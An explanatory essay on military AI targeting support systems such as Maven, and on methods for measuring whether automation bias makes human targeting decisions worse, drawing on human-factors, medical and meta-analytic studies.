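# When military AI decision support makes human decisions worse, and how to detect it

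## AI decision support and the people who decide

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers a person an assessment, a target or a plan, leaving the decision to that person. Armed forces use these systems for many jobs, including supply, maintenance and the care of casualties. The most contested use is in targeting, the process by which a military chooses what to attack and with what. The United States has used such software against Iran, Israel has used it in Gaza, and Ukraine uses it against Russia. About 50,000 people were using the main American system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). American and Ukrainian officials both describe the software as helping a human who makes the decision.

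### From sensor to strike

Suppose an enemy may be storing missiles in a warehouse on the edge of a town. American doctrine describes publicly and in detail how a military would deal with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, the staff develop and prioritise targets, planners match each one with suitable weapons or other means, the commander decides and assigns forces, units carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Most of what matters for the warehouse happens in the second phase.

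Armed forces collect far more satellite images, drone video and intercepted phone calls than people can review. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

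AI is first used at this stage, when a computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures scans the footage and draws a box round anything that resembles its examples. Other software then combines the detections with radar, intercepts and location data on one map. According to press accounts collected in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), the American system's display marks potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones, such as civilian infrastructure, with blue boxes. So an analyst may well first see the warehouse already marked as a potential target.

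If the warehouse looks worth pursuing, it is nominated as a target. Analysts open an electronic folder for the intelligence and legal information about it, and once the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse joins a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet it, which means checking whether the folder describes the building correctly. The Joint Chiefs reserve vetting for targets that the commander thinks people could easily mischaracterise, or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would overstretch the agencies. An unfavourable answer does not bind the commander.

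Candidate targets next go through validation, which checks them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may use its weapons). A board usually does this, and a military lawyer advises. The staff also keep a no-strike list of places and things that the law or the rules of engagement protect. If the warehouse passes, it goes on a list of validated targets, and a commander or a delegate later approves a ranked list for attack.

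AI can be used again in choosing the weapon. In the American system, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel. After the strike, analysts study new imagery to judge the damage and whether to attack again, and the same software can store their assessments.

Militaries use a compressed targeting sequence, the "kill chain", for targets that may soon move away, such as mobile missile launchers. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, the manual version could take 15 to 20 minutes from an observer's first sighting to opening fire. The ministry says AI saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching imagery for signs of the enemy. It also reports that its recognition software identifies 70%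 of enemy equipment in real time. The software helps a great deal, but an analyst who looked only where it pointed would miss much of the other 30%.

Whether the sequence takes weeks or minutes, each person in it works mostly from what the previous one handed over. The analyst sees a box on an image. The lawyer sees a folder about a missile store and mainly has to judge whether striking a missile store in that place would be lawful, not whether the building is one. The commander sees an entry on a ranked list. A wrong label at the start can therefore pass through several checks made in good faith, none of which involves looking at the image again.

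### What the software offers

The boxes drawn on the warehouse image are the simplest product of decision support, and probably the easiest to check, because the analyst can look at the image underneath. Other products give the user less to check them against.

Some systems score people. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly searched records from Pakistan's mobile phone network for patterns of travel and contact typical of couriers for terrorist groups. It gave each person a score, with high scores marking suspected couriers. The scores were used in drone strikes and other operations, though probably as only one part of the identification. Israel reportedly used Lavender to rate people in Gaza in a similar way, and Gospel to propose buildings as targets. A user who doubts a person's score has no photograph to check. The user can examine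 the calls and journeys behind the score, if the software shows them and there is time, but those are the same data that produced it.

Ranking systems put targets or weapons in order, and the user sees the top of the list. Someone has to decide in advance which criteria determine the order, such as speed or military value, and the user may not be able to see that choice.

Other systems draft plans, known in the military as "courses of action". A plan might specify which aircraft strikes which target and when. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language, have made these tools much more common. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of the Maven programme, has described how such models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues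 (2024) are uneasy about early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, suggests plans and sends commands to a drone. One concern is that an assistant that accepts any request doesn't show users which tasks it has been tested for, and its conversational manner encourages them to treat it as a companion. They add that some questions, such as where the enemy will go next, have no reliable answer however good the model is, because the answer depends partly on what the enemy decides.

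Critics put weight on whether a system describes a situation or recommends an action. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contrasts two outputs about the same vehicle. One classifies it as an armoured fighting vehicle, while the other gives 85% confidence that it is a threatening enemy tank and advises a strike with long-range artillery. The ICRC urges particular caution about the second kind of output because getting from the image to the advice takes so many assumptions. It also separates older software, which follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input, from systems that learn from examples and can fail in ways that testers did not foresee. Militaries have relied for decades on aids of the older kind, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed.

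None of these systems is in itself an autonomous weapon. They produce information and leave a person to act on it, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it in comments to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Much policy makes the same distinction, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. But knowing that a person takes the last step does little to establish how much that person contributes before taking it. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", because it implies that the effect on the human is good.

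### Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to forces in the field, at first to process drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the leading role. Shabibi (2026) distinguishes two things called Maven in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. One is a family of computer-vision algorithms, which US forces took to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The other is Maven Smart System, the display that combines the different feeds.

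When most users say Maven, they mean the display. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A user can pick a detected object, compare the means of attacking it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

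If Cukor's figure is even roughly right, analysts could have gained a lot of time to think. Whether they did depends on whether commanders used the saved hours to examine each target more closely or to take on more targets. Stanley told the conference that Harper covered that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that in exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had a staff of more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one exercise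 in June 2023. CSIS and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeat the comparison, so readers can easily mistake one assessment for three findings. The assessment is also limited because it compares performance in exercises with performance in a war.

It is also an assessment of efficiency, and doesn't show how often either cell picked the wrong building. The general who championed Maven at the corps judged its progress by how efficiently the force could target, and by that measure a hundredfold cut in staff is remarkable. Army leaders hoped to go further, to a thousand decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. That is one every 3.6 seconds, though presumably several people would share them.

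CSIS is confident that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because the interface lets people validate the labels that the AI has applied. This argument is weak as it stands, because giving people a chance to check the labels doesn't guarantee that they will check them well when hundreds arrive and most are right.

### Why the person is there

Militaries keep a person in the process to catch the software's errors and to supply judgement it lacks. In the ICRC's reading of the law of war, a person must judge whether the civilian harm an attack is likely to cause would be excessive in relation to its military advantage, and no technical indicator can replace that judgement. The person can do this work only while still able to notice that something is wrong and to disagree, and using the system may weaken that ability.

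Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that decision support "can degrade rather than augment" the judgement on which compliance with the law depends. Arthur Holland Michel, in a report that the ICRC commissioned, describes one way this could happen. When software merges several analyses into a single output, people who used to contribute to each analysis may be left only to approve or reject the result. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap. An army in that position could still name a responsible officer after a bad strike, but the officer would have done little to prevent it. Faster, wider analysis could also help commanders meet their duty to weigh the information available to them, as the ICRC acknowledges. Which effect is stronger needs to be measured, and may differ between systems and users.

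Automation bias, or excessive reliance, means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system gave no alert.

Insufficient reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice that is as good as or better than one's own judgement. An analyst tired of false detections may dismiss a correct detection of a launcher, or a correct warning that a building is a clinic.

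Concern about how automation affects the people who oversee it is much older than military AI. It comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, particularly in cockpits and industrial control rooms. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest, watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events and lose skills they seldom practise, so the operator has to take over in a difficult situation with little recent practice. Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation brings in a computer because it decides better or faster than people can, it can hardly expect a person to check each decision as it happens, and this argument applies almost unchanged to targeting.

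Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*. They defined misuse as relying on automation too much, and disuse as neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard to how this affects the performance of the people who remain. Part of the responsibility for poor decisions therefore lies with whoever decided how many AI outputs an analyst should check in an hour.

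## How to tell whether a decision-maker is better or worse off

An AI system undermines a person's judgement if that person decides worse with it than they would have without it, given the same cases, time and other information. If an officer approves a strike on the wrong building after reading the system's assessment, the mistake alone doesn't show that the system caused it, because the officer might have made the same mistake with a paper map.

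That comparison can cover all of a person's work or single cases. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, judge case by case, and count it as harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. Researchers can't observe this in a single case, because an analyst who has seen the advice can no longer judge the image without it, so they have to estimate how often it happens across many cases and people. Straitouri and colleagues studied software that makes the user choose from a shortlist of possible answers. They found a trade-off between average accuracy and harm, so a designer who wants less harm may have to accept lower average accuracy. A system can therefore raise someone's average accuracy and still make them worse at a particular kind of case.

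### Human alone, AI alone and joint performance

Measuring either kind of damage starts with three scores on the same cases: the person's without the system (human alone), the system's without the person (AI alone), and the person's with the system (joint performance). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two kinds of success: augmentation, where joint performance beats the human alone, and synergy, where it beats both the human alone and the AI alone.

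In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI system that was itself right 73% of the time. This was augmentation, because the system improved their accuracy, but not synergy, because they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. There was synergy when people classified photographs of birds using the same interface and an equally accurate system, as they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

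The outcome that matters most here is impairment, the opposite of augmentation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses this term and explains how useful information could cause it. An ideal reasoner is never worse off for learning something relevant, because they can always ignore it. Real people may misuse the information, and they end up worse off when the harm from misusing it is greater than the information's benefit.

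Amin and colleagues model misuse as double-counting. Suppose an analyst suspects a warehouse because of an intercepted phone call, and a system then gives the warehouse a high score, largely because of the same call. The analyst seems to have two reasons for suspicion but has little more than one. In the model, if the person and the system share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak system makes the person's decisions worse, and it would be better to withhold its advice until it improves. This result is derived mathematically from an assumed kind of mistake, not measured in analysts. But shared evidence is likely to be common in targeting, where people and software often draw on the same feeds.

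### What an average can hide

A little arithmetic connects the three scores. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Let r be the share of final decisions that are correct when the AI is right, and w the share that are correct when it is wrong. Every case falls into one group or the other, so

joint accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·w

Suppose a reviewer decides whether buildings are in military use and, working alone, is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. The reviewer then gets a system that is right 90% of the time. When the system is right, the reviewer's final decision is right 95% of the time. When the system is wrong, the reviewer usually goes along with it and is right only 20% of the time. Joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%.

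This would look like a success in a test that reported only averages, because the reviewer's overall accuracy has risen by seven and a half percentage points. Over 1,000 buildings, the reviewer gets 135 more right among the 900 that the system labels correctly, but 60 fewer right among the 100 that it labels wrongly, where the reviewer's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 20%. If the reviewer is there to catch the system's errors, the reviewer has become much worse at the job.

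The average gain also depends on the system staying accurate. If the enemy changes its camouflage and p drops to 0.60, but the reviewer keeps treating the advice as before, joint accuracy falls to 65%.

| AI alone (p) | Human alone | Joint performance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 65% |

The aid does harm on average when p is below 0.80. In general, for a person whose unaided accuracy is h on every kind of case, the break-even point is (h − w)/(r − w), provided that r is greater than w. When p is 0.60, the joint score still beats the AI alone, so a tester who compared only those two scores would conclude that human review was working, even though the reviewer would do far better without the system. This reviewer never achieves synergy, however accurate the system is. Synergy requires the person to correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce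 by overruling it when it is right. When p is 0.90, the reviewer corrects 20 of the AI's errors in 1,000 cases but introduces 45.

A w of about 0.20 has been observed among inexperienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right (r) and 19.8% when it was wrong (w). For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results don't establish how much damage the suggestions did, because the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder, and the comparison doesn't include the same readers' scores without suggestions.

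That missing score matters because people and software often struggle with the same cases. I assumed for simplicity that my reviewer was 80% accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but real studies need to measure unaided accuracy separately for each situation. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides the data needed for this from seven sets of medical decisions, in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then decided.

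In one of the seven, 21 specialists diagnosed 504 video clips of growths in the bowel with a real AI tool. The specialists were 77% accurate alone and the AI 73%, but together they reached 80%, which is clear synergy. Yet on the clips the AI got wrong, using it lowered the specialists' accuracy from 52% to 42%. Those clips were also harder for the specialists, who alone scored 86% on the clips the AI got right. Even when a team meets the more demanding standard of synergy, its decisions can be worse in the cases where the AI fails.

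In the knee-scan study from the same collection, by contrast, twelve radiologists improved by only about one point overall, from 76% to 77%, while the simulated AI scored 80%. Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which people become reluctant to correct a strong system. The knee-scan data don't fit that explanation well. When the AI was right and a radiologist's first answer was wrong, the radiologist kept the wrong answer 84% of the time, which looks more like stubbornness than deference to the AI.

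People who rarely take advice gain less from a good system, but they are also harmed less by a bad one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first answer, people switched only 34% of the time if it was right and kept their answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Subtracting the paper's estimates from one another suggests that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong, for an average gain of roughly three points. If those effects stayed constant, the aid would go on helping until the AI's accuracy fell to about 49%. For the deferential reviewer in the example, it stopped helping at 80%.

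The rate at which people follow advice is a poor measure of whether it improves their decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Joint accuracy is 100% if the person overrules exactly the wrong answers, and 33% if they overrule only right ones. A log showing that officers reject a third of an AI system's targets therefore doesn't establish that the rejected targets were wrong.

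### False alarms and misses

Accuracy weights every error equally. Labeling a clinic as a command post lowers an analyst's accuracy as much as labeling a command post as a clinic, but a commander would not regard the two errors as interchangeable.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 buildings are in military use. Analyst A correctly flags 90 of the military buildings but also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 civilian ones. Analyst B flags 50 military buildings and 50 civilian ones. Both classify 900 buildings correctly, so both are 90% accurate. Someone who called every building civilian without examining the evidence would also be 90% accurate.

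Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell military buildings from civilian ones. The decision threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence that person wants before saying "military". Both come from the hit rate H (the share of military buildings flagged) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of civilian buildings flagged):

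sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell the two kinds of building apart. A positive c means the person is reluctant to say "military", and a negative c means they say it readily.

Analyst A has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero. Analyst B has a d′ of 1.59 and a c of 0.80, so B is worse at telling military buildings from civilian ones and more reluctant to flag a building as military. If A became as cautious as B but kept the same skill, A would wrongly flag about 17 civilian buildings instead of 90, but would miss about 31 military ones instead of 10.

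Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In standard theory, a person should answer "military" only when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a military building than from a civilian one. The threshold depends on how common each kind of building is and how harmful each error is. With nine civilian buildings for every military one, and a false alarm five times as harmful as a miss, the evidence should be at least 45 times as likely to come from a military building. A statistician can calculate the threshold, but commanders and lawyers have to decide how to weigh the harms, and they should do so before the test.

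AI advice can shift a person's decision threshold without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some got recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations required less evidence before saying that the theme was present, while those who explored the evidence themselves kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not protect against the shift.

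The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the size of the effect may be different for intelligence analysts, but the same measurement problem applies. If targeting software lowered analysts' thresholds in this way, they would flag more clinics and miss fewer command posts, and their accuracy score might not change.

The same measures can describe how people handle the advice itself. Following correct advice counts as a hit, and following wrong advice as a false alarm. For yes-or-no decisions, the reviewer in the worked example agrees with the AI 95% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.80 and a strong bias towards acceptance. The answers the reviewer gave before seeing any advice matched the AI's 80% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, a d′ of 1.68. Agreement before the reviewer saw the advice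 was therefore a much better sign that the AI was right than agreement afterwards, and an army that treats the reviewer's approval as confirmation is relying on the weaker sign.

A fair test of sensitivity includes both planted errors and items that look surprising but are true, and it penalises people who reject the true ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that scores only caught errors rewards indiscriminate suspicion. The test needs plenty of both kinds of item, because a person who catches three errors out of three has a hit rate of 100%, for which the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. Statisticians can make the estimate finite with a small correction to the counts, but three cases are still too few for it to be useful.

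### Time, workload and confidence

Speed is usually the reason for buying the software, so it should be one of the outcomes measured. In its planning experiments, the US Air Force looked at both how fast staff produced plans and how sound the plans were. In Benk and Miller's study, people given only a recommendation took an average of 29 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48 seconds for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, and were about as accurate.

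Saving time is a real benefit, but a reviewer who uses that time to assess more cases can make more errors in total, even with better accuracy. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example used to assess 100 buildings a day at 80% accuracy, making 20 errors. With the system, the reviewer assesses 200 a day at 87.5% accuracy and makes 25 errors. A test should therefore report errors per case, errors per day and the time each case took.

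Workload means how much of a person's attention and effort a task takes. Two analysts may be equally accurate in a quiet test even though one has no attention to spare, and the difference may appear only when a second urgent target arrives. Testers usually ask people to rate their own workload, which is easy to do. But a person who has stopped checking the AI's output may well report that the work is easy, so a low rating is a good sign only if the person still catches the AI's errors as reliably as before.

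Confidence matters because it affects whether people ask for help. An analyst who is wrong but unsure may call a colleague or request another drone pass, while one who is certain passes the label on. Testers can ask people how sure they are of each decision, then check whether decisions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time and whether people are surer when they are right than when they are wrong. Campagner and colleagues recommend recording both measures alongside accuracy, because people who can sense when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to overrule the machine. If an AI system raised an analyst's confidence equally on right and wrong answers, the analyst might seek help with fewer of the wrong ones, even if accuracy stayed the same.

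### What experiments have found on average

The broadest evidence on joint performance is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, so there was no synergy (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Synergy was negative (−0.27) in tasks where people chose between set options, as they do in most targeting decisions. It was positive (0.19) in tasks where people created something, such as text or images, but that average came from only 34 results and was not clearly different from zero.

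Relative ability made the biggest difference. The combination beat both the people and the AI when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone was better (g = −0.54). Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, suggested in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The meta-analysis did not test this explanation directly. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic, since a very accurate system leaves people few errors to fix and many correct answers to wrongly overrule.

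The augmentation result is encouraging for military readers, but it isn't reassurance. It describes average performance, and the reviewer in the worked example would have counted as a success. It is also probably somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish studies showing augmentation more readily than studies that don't. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, and results varied enormously between experiments. Most studies used a single measure, such as accuracy, and didn't weigh one kind of error against another.

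The search also stopped at studies published by June 2023, before most research on large language models. In the same team's update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. The findings barely changed, with a g of 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. Only 171 of the results could be used to estimate synergy, because most experimenters never measured how the AI performed alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, but the agreement with the earlier, manual review is some reason to believe the result.

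A more serious objection is that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only ten of the papers had conditions with such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though the uncertainty ranges for both figures include zero.

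The difference between results with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its advice. With explanations, the synergy score was 0.30 when people got feedback and −0.31 when they didn't. This is consistent with people needing feedback to learn which explanations to believe. However, the 0.30 figure is based on 24 results, and its interval also includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

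I find the learning argument plausible. Soldiers can train with a system for months, which gives them an advantage over someone hired online for half an hour, but they learn from that time only if someone tells them when they were wrong. An analyst who labels a warehouse as a missile store may never find out what was in it, and a strike may leave little to inspect. Unless training provides that feedback, the less favourable results are probably the better guide.

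### Which baseline when a person must decide

If law or policy requires a human to make the decision, an army can't field the AI alone. It is then not by itself a reason to reject a system that people using it do no better than the AI would alone. The main question is whether the army's people decide better with the system than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this augmentation, and accept it as the appropriate measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

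Evaluators need to choose the "without it" case carefully. The best-known comparison for Maven is with the far larger staff of 2003, which few armies could go back to. Comparing it with an equally small unaided team would make the software look too good if that team faced the same volume of imagery, and too bad if the team had unlimited time. The most useful baseline is whatever the force would do if it didn't buy the system, including looking at fewer targets.

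The AI-alone score is still useful because it helps show what the person contributes. If joint performance is below it, the person is changing more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones, and requiring human review is not improving average accuracy. Review might still reduce the rare errors that matter most, so errors need to be weighted by how serious they are. Some duties can't be scored, such as judging whether expected civilian harm would be excessive, because there is no answer key. A three-way comparison can then cover the facts that inform the judgement, but not the judgement itself.

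Testers can estimate how well the software would do alone without letting it decide. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a Wisconsin court where a judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. They randomly chose the hearings at which the judge saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula, and the judge made every decision. They measured the recommendation's effect on the judge by comparing hearings with and without it. They also compared the recorded recommendations with what happened later, which put limits on how well the formula would have done alone. They had to work around selective labels, the problem that the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

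The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended bail for people who would not have offended. The judge went against the recommendation at about 24% of the hearings where it was shown. A tester who assumed that the formula made better decisions would have mistaken those refusals for algorithm aversion, though they were sensible on the whole.

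Armies should also compare showing people the AI's advice with other ways of using the same software and staff. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. A human still approves every final choice. Across their ten datasets, this was about 4.5 points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice, but it required a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases. Where the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, because people judging independently tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. An army that mainly wants protection from the software's errors might reasonably choose to show people the advice, despite the lower average accuracy.

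## Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias causes commission errors, such as reporting a warehouse as a missile store because the software wrongly marked it as one, and omission errors, such as overlooking a mobile launcher because the software did not mark it. A test for one kind of error can miss the other. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) treat Patriot missile crews' firing on friendly aircraft in 2003 as a commission error.

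Omission errors are probably harder to count in real operations than commission errors. A commission error usually leaves a recommendation and an approval on file, which someone can compare with what was actually in the building. When the error is an omission, there may be no file to check, because nobody made a decision about the launcher.

One of the clearest demonstrations of commission comes from a 1992 flight simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). An automated checklist told pilots with an engine on fire to shut down the other engine. Three-quarters of them did, although their instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the automated one seems to account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

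In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs with simulated software that was supposed to warn of dangerous prescriptions. The experiment produced both kinds of error. When the software failed to warn of a real danger, students missed it more often than they did without the software (omission errors). When it raised a false alarm, many acted on it (commission errors). Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in the simpler cases, omission errors rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%. But when the warnings were correct, they greatly reduced prescribing errors.

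Wrong advice can also make qualified people perform worse than they would with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than unaided ones.

### Why people go along with it

Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka explained automation bias as a shortcut in which people use the machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People tend to save effort when they can, and accepting advice that is already there takes less effort than checking it. They may do this without thinking the machine is wiser than they are.

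If that is right, we should find that most people who follow wrong advice did not check it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a simulation in which participants supervised the life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which participants could usually verify by clicking to open between two and four readings. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds, so the clicks show which readings each participant looked at.

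In earlier studies with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of people who checked everything made the error. This favours the shortcut explanation, but doesn't account for everyone. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three causes. Some people checked incompletely, some saw contradictory readings and discounted them, and some opened the right readings without taking them in, which a click log can't distinguish from careful checking.

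Excessive trust better explains why some people see contrary evidence and still side with the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one. Telling participants why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though they also learned that it had made twice as many errors as they had. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate in a game. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they got no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

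Specialists also accept wrong advice, though perhaps less often. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathologists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This helped in 29 cases, and in the other 38 it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7% of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the figure can't be compared with the 75% of pilots who shut down the wrong engine.

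Some of those pathologists may have deferred because they were unsure of themselves, which could have been reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. That definition works for scoring a test, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the pathologist, who may have had no way of knowing how good the system was on that slide.

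A third explanation is that people are too busy to check. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found that automation bias also affected people with only one task. These people were typically making a diagnosis, not monitoring a process, and the advice was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias depends on cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, whether or not that load comes from multitasking.

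Their conclusion is plausible, but few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. Some experiments also don't fully support it. In the prescribing experiment, neither harder cases nor interruptions affected the number of errors. Time pressure did not make Rosbach's pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did give in under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

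Each explanation may hold under different conditions. Skitka's team found that believing that computers are superior strongly predicted compliance when the contradictory information was in plain view. When people had to work to find the information, attention and effort mattered much more than belief. Targeting involves both conditions. An analyst may have the image on the same screen as the box, but a record that the building recently became a clinic could be in another database. Telling the analyst how often the system is wrong may help in the first case, but putting the record on the screen would probably do more good in the second.

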